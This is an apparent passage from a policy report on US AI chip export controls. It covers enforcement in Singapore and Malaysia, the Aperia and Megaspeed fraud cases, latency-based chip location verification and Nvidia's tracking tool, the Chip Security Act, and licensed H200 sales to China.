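BIS now requires a licence for most advanced AI chips going to Singapore or Malaysia, but its agents cannot search a warehouse or arrest a director in either country. Only the local authorities can do that, and they enforce local law. In Singapore, sending servers on to China without a US licence is not in itself a crime. Malaysia has had its own permit requirement since July 2025.

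### What a transit country can do

A transit country is one that goods pass through on their way somewhere else. While the goods are there, customs officers can open the crates, and the police can question people, search offices and freeze bank accounts, but only if they suspect a breach of their own country's law.

Singapore and Malaysia both control trade in weapons and related goods, and as UN members they must carry out Security Council sanctions. The United States adopted its chip controls alone, so other countries have no such duty to apply them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Singapore does expect companies to take such controls into account, and its police investigate anyone who uses fraud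 to get around them.

Singapore would find it awkward to go further. If it enforced American controls on chips, China could ask it to enforce Chinese controls on rare earths too, and doing so would mean stopping some American companies.

Authorities in a transit country can also trace only part of a shipment's route. At a press conference in March 2025, K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said his officers knew that American suppliers had sent servers to Singapore and that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but not whether they had stayed there (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). To find out, Singapore asked the United States for the suppliers' records and Malaysia for information about where the servers went next.

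According to the ministry, Super Micro gave the police "limited cooperation", and Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September onwards, with little result. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, would not guess why, but said that law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). US prosecutors may have been protecting their own case against Super Micro's co-founder, which they unsealed in March 2026.

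The missing records may have affected the Megaspeed investigation. Police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to link Alice Huang to false declarations about servers. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Six other people remain under investigation, but none has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

A transit country can also let foreign inspectors in, as Singapore did when BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025. The company took part voluntarily. The ministry says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through this visit, although the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024.

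### Goods billed in Singapore and goods that pass through it

Billing figures greatly overstate Singapore's importance as a destination for chips. In one quarter of 2024, customers billed there accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. (The 18 per cent mentioned in connection with Megaspeed is for the full financial year.) In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

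Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Nvidia attributes the gap to customers who centralise their invoicing in Singapore.

| Transaction | Does Nvidia count it as a Singapore sale? | What can Singapore's officers inspect? |
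|---|---|---|
| A multinational's Singapore office buys from Nvidia for a site in Texas | Yes | The office's paperwork |
| A Singapore company buys from an American server maker and sends the servers to Malaysia | Probably not, because Nvidia sold the chips to the server maker | The crates, while they are in Singapore, and the customs declarations |
| A Singapore data centre buys from the same server maker and installs the servers | Probably not | The running servers |

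The servers in the Singapore fraud case belong in the middle row, so many of them may not appear in Nvidia's Singapore figures. A fall in those figures would therefore not mean that smuggling had declined. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, and even 1 per cent of it would buy more than 5,000 servers at $250,000 each.

### The Singapore fraud case

On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations in Singapore and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud the next day. The raids came a month after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful AI assistant and US officials began asking whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said the case had started with an anonymous tip-off, not a request from any government. He said he had no information that the servers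 in the case had gone to DeepSeek, or to China at all.

The case has grown since then. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people:

| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Former chief executive of the Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering, 11 charges |
| Jenny Lim | Aperia's chief financial officer | Fraud and money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Aperia's head of sales | Fraud and money laundering |
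| Li Ming, a Chinese national | Controller of a company called Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud and fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the benefits of crime, 41 charges |

They have also charged six companies: three in the Aperia Group, Luxuriate Your Life, and the two linked to Shi.

Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) dates the alleged false statements from November 2023 to February 2025. Prosecutors say Li instead told Super Micro in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. At the time, a Singapore company without a Chinese parent could generally have run such a leasing business lawfully, even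 with Chinese customers. If the charge is right, Li's cover story therefore gave Super Micro no legal reason to refuse the sale.

Shi's charges give the best idea of the quantities. His two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, an average of 22 servers each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)). Police have not said how many chips the servers held. If each held eight, the total would be:

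917 × 8 = 7,336 chips

That is slightly more than Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy in the Hao Global case. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* values the servers in the wider case at more than US$390 million. At US$250,000 each, that would be about 1,560 servers. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some servers twice.

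Prosecutors also accuse Wei of spending more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house. Police have barred its sale and valued it at about S$55 million.

### Why prosecutors charged fraud

Singapore's courts cannot convict anyone of breaking the EAR, so prosecutors had to rely on Singapore's Penal Code. They used section 424B, on fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Shanmugam described the offence as making false statements to induce people to do something they would not otherwise have done. In this case, the suppliers allegedly sold servers they would have withheld had they known who would use them.

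The suppliers need not have lost money, and were presumably paid in full, but US export controls gave them a strong reason to care about the end user. The controls therefore help to explain why the alleged lie mattered, although breaking them is not the offence.

Prosecutors must prove that the statements were false and that the defendants were dishonest. In principle they do not have to prove that a particular chip exceeded BIS's limits or that any server reached China, which makes some of their work easier. If Aperia meant to keep the servers and decided to sell them six months later, its original statement might have been true. The best answer to that defence would be evidence that a buyer was already waiting elsewhere, and some of that evidence is probably outside Singapore.

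The charges against Shi extend the case to someone who may never have spoken to the suppliers. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia International had obtained the servers by fraud, which makes them the proceeds of crime. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, so a later buyer has reason to ask how the seller got its stock.

Wei denies the allegations. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), from The Straits Times, mentions no formal plea but quotes a statement from Wei's lawyers that he and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. The lawyers referred to "regulatory flux" and to deals that had to satisfy several countries' rules.

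Confusing rules could help Wei if the dispute is about what "end user" meant, but they would not explain a plain lie about who was getting the servers. A cloud provider that owns servers and rents them out might honestly have called itself the end user, as many did before November 2026. That would be much harder to argue for servers that Aperia had already agreed to sell.

The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies for 14 August 2026. Prosecutors charged another defendant, Shi, in November. The allegations remain unproven.

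### Malaysia's permit requirement

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips "of US origin", or moving them through the country, needed a strategic trade permit. The requirement took effect immediately.

The ministry based the requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. It requires anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that goods will be misused or used for a restricted activity to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment. A freight company with such a suspicion about 20 servers due to fly from Penang to Hong Kong on 1 September would have to give notice by 2 August. The duty can apply even if the servers only change planes in Malaysia. The ministry said it was still considering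 whether to add the chips to the controlled list.

The ministry's announcement implied that every shipment needed a permit, but under the clause behind it, the duty to notify depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. The Act also deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, so an exporter could argue that a sale to a Chinese online retailer involves no restricted activity. Adding the chips to the list would remove most of the basis for that argument.

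The term "US origin" is also slightly awkward, because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. The ministry presumably meant chips that American companies design or that US controls cover, but a defendant might ask a court to read the term literally.

The permit also covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it, but does not give the authorities a list of who has imported them. This weakness became obvious in late 2026, when Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian officials lacked the customer records they needed to stop illegal re-exports (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). BIS should be able to compile such a list for new deliveries from licence applications and suppliers' reports, but it would need the sellers' records for older ones.

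Enforcement seems to have been modest so far. In November 2026, sixteen months after the permit requirement began, Johari said that officials were investigating alleged re-exports, and his deputy told parliament that the government would review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Neither announced a conviction. Smugglers who misdeclare their goods will not apply for a permit, which leaves customs officers with the difficulty that American investigators had in New York, where smugglers allegedly declared Nvidia hardware as adapters.

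### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Singapore's government offered to help American inspectors, but not to do the inspections itself. The day after BIS released the rule, Lawrence Wong said the government could facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore. A week later he described plans for "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (quoted by the journalist Wong, 2026, in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He added that Singapore had asked the Americans for information and had not received all of it.

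Voluntary inspections could work well for data centres that want to keep buying chips, since they have good reason to cooperate. A front company could refuse a visit, but BIS could treat the refusal as grounds for denying licences. In return, Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access" to American technology. Teo discussed practical arrangements for this with Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department on 17 November.

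Malaysia's response was less settled. On 18 November Johari said data centres should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties. His ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the US had formally set out what it wanted (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

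The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, speaking in parliament on 1 December, accepted a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He refused to apply similar limits to investors from China or elsewhere. Despite the headline, his remarks were about chips made in Malaysia. They leave open how far his government will help to enforce the rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

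### What each government stands to gain or lose

Access to chips is the strongest reason for both governments to cooperate. BIS can refuse licences for their data centres, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) predicted that the rule would create a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with local operators worse off than American cloud companies. Washington might reduce that disadvantage for a government that earns its trust.

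Singapore appears to have fairly little to lose by cooperating. Few of the chips billed there ever arrive, and Lawrence Wong thought the country could manage losing some transshipment. He was more worried about supplies for local companies. Singapore also has about 6,000 American companies and a reputation as an honest place to do business, which the fraud case has already damaged somewhat. It holds back mainly on the principle that other countries do not write its laws.

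Malaysia has more at stake with both the United States and China. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Google alone is investing US$15 billion in the country. China has long been its largest trading partner. Malaysia's data centres need American chips, but some also depend on Chinese tenants, and until November 2026 they could generally have both. If Malaysian officials press operators to drop Chinese customers, expensive data centres may be left empty, but if they do too little, BIS may withhold the chips that new data centres need.

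Washington can stop servers from being shipped to Malaysia by refusing the supplier a licence, which doesn't require Malaysia's consent. Once chips are in the country, it needs Malaysian help, because only local officers can open a crate at the port or demand a company's records. That gives Anwar's government some bargaining power, and Johari has already said he wants the list of importers in return.

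## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of chip importers, but the list would give only the first address of each server, and someone could move the server after delivery. Supporters of tighter controls therefore want to check chips' locations electronically while the chips are running. Nvidia already has software that estimates a chip's location, and in November 2026 the company said it would require many foreign cloud providers to use it. By 9 December, Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported AI chips.

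### How a reply time limits the distance

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a quick reply has to come from nearby. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted organisation runs a server at a known place, called a landmark server.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature is a code that nobody can produce without the key.
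4. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the distance is at most:

200 km/ms × reply time / 2

If signals travel at 200 kilometres per millisecond and the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. All of these slow the reply, so the server can repeat the challenge several times and use the fastest result. A very cautious checker would use the speed of radio signals, almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit of about 1,500 kilometres.

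Whether a 10-millisecond reply rules out China depends on where the server is. The distances below are approximate straight lines and leave out islands in the South China Sea:

| Landmark server | Nearest Chinese province | Distance | Reply time needed to rule out China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,970 km | Under 19.7 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | Under 8.3 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian | 180 km | Under 1.8 ms |
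| Hanoi | Guangxi | 130 km | Under 1.3 ms |

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. A chip that replies to a server in Bangkok in that time could still be in a strip of Yunnan, and one that replies to a server in Hanoi could be in Guangzhou, Hong Kong or Kunming. The method therefore works well for data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and most of Indonesia, but needs much faster connections in northern Vietnam or Taiwan.

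A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, it could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, or in neighbouring Johor on a badly configured network. The checker would have to try again, use another server or send someone to look.

An internet address is much easier to fake than a reply time. A user in Shenzhen can route traffic through Johor and appear to be in Malaysia, but a challenge sent from Singapore still has to travel to the chip in Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. A machine in Johor could answer sooner only if it had a copy of the chip's secret key.

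The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Johor from Kuala Lumpur, but not to reveal that an operator had moved servers to another warehouse in the same city.

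### Nvidia's tracking software

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that engineers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. Nvidia privately showed customers a location feature before it announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report, described a program that customers would install on their servers. It would estimate which country the chips were in from chip data and the time the chips took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

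At first, Nvidia offered the software as an optional service for monitoring the temperature, performance and power use of a customer's chips. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). An optional service could hardly prevent smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made a similar criticism at the time.

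Nvidia tightened its tracking of AI chips during the Megaspeed scandal. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

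The tool apparently remains optional for other customers. This is a large gap, because several of the smuggling cases involved buyers that were not cloud providers, such as Hao Global and Janford Realtor.

Nvidia describes the software as a small program on each server that sends data to a cloud service. The service lists the customer's chips, reports faults and uses cryptography to confirm that the chips are genuine and unaltered. To check the chips' location, it measures how long they take to respond and compares the results with expected values, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

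This kind of estimate can be weaker than the distance limit described above, because an owner can easily delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A chip in southern China might therefore pass for one in a more distant country. To rule out China, Nvidia would need a reply too fast to have come from there. It would also need to check the chip's identity in the same exchange that it times, since otherwise a different machine could send the timed reply.

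Customers see the results on a dashboard, and Nvidia presumably can too, because the data goes to its cloud service. BIS's access is less clear. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests customers pass on the results when BIS asks. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as a way for regulators and Nvidia to verify locations. If BIS depends on reports from customers, it needs a way to check that they have included every chip.

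By 30 November Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, a year earlier, so the tool covered only a small part of the chips Nvidia had sold abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on controlled chips (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

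Later versions gave the department more time and more choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, listed three acceptable kinds of check and let the department approve others:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that has continuous and secure control of the chips;
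- location checks through a trusted landmark server.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year. It would require exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone had illegally diverted them, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible when the law passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one mechanism would be enough and that the department would choose it. The department could therefore comply with the law without using reply times. If it accepted certificates, the result might resemble the voluntary guidance of May 2025, except that the signer would have to be from an American company.

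In June 2026 Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment to add the measure to the annual defence bill. The amendment would require the Commerce Department to start by assessing possible mechanisms and developing incentives for the industry to adopt them. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Negotiators may have changed the deadline and the list of mechanisms since the earlier versions.

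The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was likely to pass the bill within days. Lawmakers had included the chip measures after Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, approved them the week before. A year earlier, Nvidia had led successful lobbying to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. As of 9 December, the tracking requirement was not law. Even if it passes before the end of the year with a one-year deadline, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.

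In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's technical staff telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool supports his account. It may still be infeasible, as the association suggests, to make every exported chip, including those from smaller designers, pass a check that stands up in court.

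### Objections to location checks

The most obvious problem is that a chip cannot respond to a location check if it is switched off or disconnected from the internet. A research institute in China could run smuggled chips on an isolated network for years. The check would then show only that the chips had stopped responding, so its value depends on how BIS follows up. BIS could ask the registered owner for an explanation, inspect the site, and refuse licences for more chips if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

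Legitimate data centres also have silent chips. If the hypothetical Malaysian company from the May 2025 example has 4,000 chips and one per cent are out of service at any time, 40 chips, or five servers, will be silent. A smuggler could hide a few missing servers among these for a while, but BIS would notice if the same serial numbers stayed silent for months or if all 500 servers went silent.

New chips waiting for a data centre to have power are harder to check, because they cannot respond to a location request while they are still in their boxes. A tracking rule therefore needs to limit how long a buyer may leave chips uninstalled before an inspector opens the boxes.

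Stolen keys would be more serious, because they would produce false answers rather than no answer. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use it on another machine near the landmark server. If every chip has its own key, a thief would have to repeat the work for each one, which is impractical for a shipment of thousands. A design flaw that exposed many keys at once could defeat the whole system until the manufacturer fixed it. Checkers can look for warning signs, such as the same key being used in two places, and can combine the electronic check with occasional visits.

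Older chips are a gap in location checking that will shrink slowly. Nvidia introduced its location feature first for Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The software relies on security functions that Nvidia's chips have had since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so Nvidia may be able to extend it to those. The A100, which appears in the Janford indictment and in several Chinese tenders, predates Hopper. The March version of the bill covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. It would not clearly cover a server that is already in Malaysia and stays with the same owner. It also would not cover a chip sold inside the United States, as Hsu's were, until somebody exported it.

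The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a way into the systems the chips power, including those of US allies. Using security functions already in the chip reduces that risk, but the tracking program is still extra software that runs inside a data centre and sends information out. Nvidia has made its version open source, so outsiders can at least check it for flaws. Operators of highly sensitive systems might prefer inspections, which the earlier versions of the bill allowed.

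Critics also fear that tracking would lead to a "kill switch", a way for Nvidia or Washington to turn off a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It doesn't ban a company from adding one. Nvidia has said that its software has no kill switch and cannot disable chips, according to a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star. Customers will accept the software more easily without a kill switch, but a smuggled chip will work as well as before.

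Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, which Nvidia denies. A legal tracking requirement would make those accusations more persuasive to Chinese buyers, even if the software could only report a location. The US government would have little objection if fear of tracking deterred people in China from buying smuggled chips. The commercial damage would come from losing lawful sales in China and sales to buyers in other countries who do not want an American company monitoring their data centres.

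Direct costs should be fairly low because Fleet Intelligence is free and a few landmark servers can cover a region, but staff time may cost more. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers in Malaysia were already going through "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the November licence rule. He would still gladly install the tool if it helped customers get their chips approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

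### Location checks and physical inspections

Nvidia plans to continue visiting customers' sites, and it has good reason to. Visits and location checks fail in different circumstances:

| Check | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers on boxes | Boxes with the right labels are at the site | Someone has moved or copied the labels |
| Opening and switching on servers during a visit | Real chips are at an exact address that day | The operator prepares for the visit or moves the servers afterwards |
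| Timing signed replies | Particular chips are running within a certain distance, as often as anyone checks | The chips are boxed or offline, or someone has stolen their keys |

In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with dummy servers and transferred stickers. A dummy has no chip with a secret key, so it could not have signed a challenge. The $510 million worth of servers would have stopped answering challenges from spring 2025, which would have given Super Micro's auditors a reason to insist on switching some on.

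Rehman, an amateur with no legal training, criticises the bill for specifying only "periodic" inspections. An operator with enough warning can hide evidence, so Rehman wants random visits or very short notice. The Super Micro allegations support this, because two brokers allegedly had time to prepare the dummies before the Commerce Department arrived.

Electronic checks are also much faster. If one landmark server sent 40 challenges a second, it could contact all 136,000 of Megaspeed's known chips in 57 minutes. Nobody could move a server between warehouses in that time to have it counted twice, as may have been possible during Nvidia's audit. If 98 per cent of the chips answered, inspectors could concentrate on the other 2,720, which at eight chips per server means finding 340 servers instead of 17,000.

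The inspectors could use the same keys on site. They could pick servers at random, connect to them directly and have the chips sign new challenges. The signatures would confirm that the chips were genuine, and the inspectors would know which building the chips were in.

### Why location does not reveal the renter

The landmark server measures its distance from the chip, regardless of where the chip's user is. A chip in Johor would give the same reply whether a Malaysian bank or a company in Hangzhou was using it. If ByteDance rented all 36,000 B200s in its planned Malaysian cluster, every one could pass a location check. The chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States could pass too.

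Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use and performance, but this would mostly show how hard the chips were working. An operator still has to find out who its customers are, as the November 2026 rule requires, and an inspector needs contracts and account records to confirm who they are.

A location check is little help against rentals inside China either. In the reported Moonshot case, according to Grunewald, the Chinese financing filings name a drone distributor as the servers' owner and an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary as their seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the chips are in China, where US rules forbid them to be, but their owner would have no reason to install Nvidia's software.

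Huizenga's June 2026 amendment called for mechanisms to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed", while the March version mentioned only diversion. Verifying access would need records of who used the chip as well as where it was. The defence bill now before Congress addresses rentals more directly. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

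## Licensed H200 sales and the US agency's power to check buyers

A Chinese company can also buy advanced AI chips openly if BIS grants the seller a licence. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and BIS issued the conditions on 13 January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Licensed sales are a good test of how well BIS can vet a buyer, because it has the buyer's name before anything ships, whereas in smuggling cases it often learns the name too late or never.

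### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS used to presume that it would refuse such sales. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits fit closely around two chips, the H200 and the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
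|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chips for its Malaysian subsidiary, or if the seller ships them straight from the factory in Taiwan. The chips therefore travel to China through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US.

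For each product, the rule also caps the computing power exported to China and Macau at half the amount the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count starts with the product's first American sale, so the allowance never shrinks, even after American customers move on to newer chips. Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.

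Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States tests a sample of the chips there. The test should catch a seller who describes a faster chip as an H200, but it provides no information about the buyer.

The Chinese recipient does much of the work of checking users. It tells the seller how it will keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely, and the seller passes this to BIS. The seller must also list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out computing power, the seller must verify that the recipient will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from training a model on licensed H200s and publishing it for anyone to download.

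The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 more applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems very little time to describe a data centre's security and list its remote users.

### How many chips reached China

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May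 2026 and cover Nvidia and AMD chips.

Far fewer chips were delivered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to six, the total was about 30,000 to 60,000 chips.

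Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat higher number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be:

$2.4 billion / $25,000 = 96,000 chips

Some of these may have been in Hong Kong or still in transit, so the best estimate is that tens of thousands of chips were on the mainland, probably no more than about a tenth of the number approved. Neither figure includes AMD's deliveries.

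American and Chinese officials both slowed the sales. Early in 2026 a review led by the State Department held up ByteDance's licence, and Nvidia had not accepted the proposed terms for checking users, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia’s China H200 Exports Still Stalled as U.S. Presses Strict KYC Terms*. By May the United States had cleared about ten companies, but nobody had delivered any chips. China was by then deciding on imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

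Storing H200s in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, because the city counts as China under US export rules but lies outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter. If the figure is right, Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales, and nearly all of them must have arrived after Kessler's testimony in July.

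Nvidia stopped the shipments in November. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why or say whether they would resume. Too few licensed chips have been in use, and for too short a time, to tell yet whether the recipients are keeping barred users out.

### The companies BIS approved

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips had gone to such companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That percentage is correct for chips approved (272,000 of 879,868) but may not be for chips delivered. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared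 their licences, and the list does not by itself prohibit chip sales. But the rule excludes military users, so BIS ought to be able to explain why it approved sales to a company on the list.

BIS's decision to allow New Matrix, a much smaller company, to build H200s into AI computers is harder to explain. The New York Times published an investigation of the company by Ana Swanson, Kalley Huang and Keith Bradsher on 8 November 2026. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (2026), a translation of their report in the Turkish newspaper Oksijen, describes the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, as a bare grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should be. New Matrix was 17 months old and was not listed in the building's directory. Its website showed no employees, vacancies or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix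 for H200 chips* (2026).

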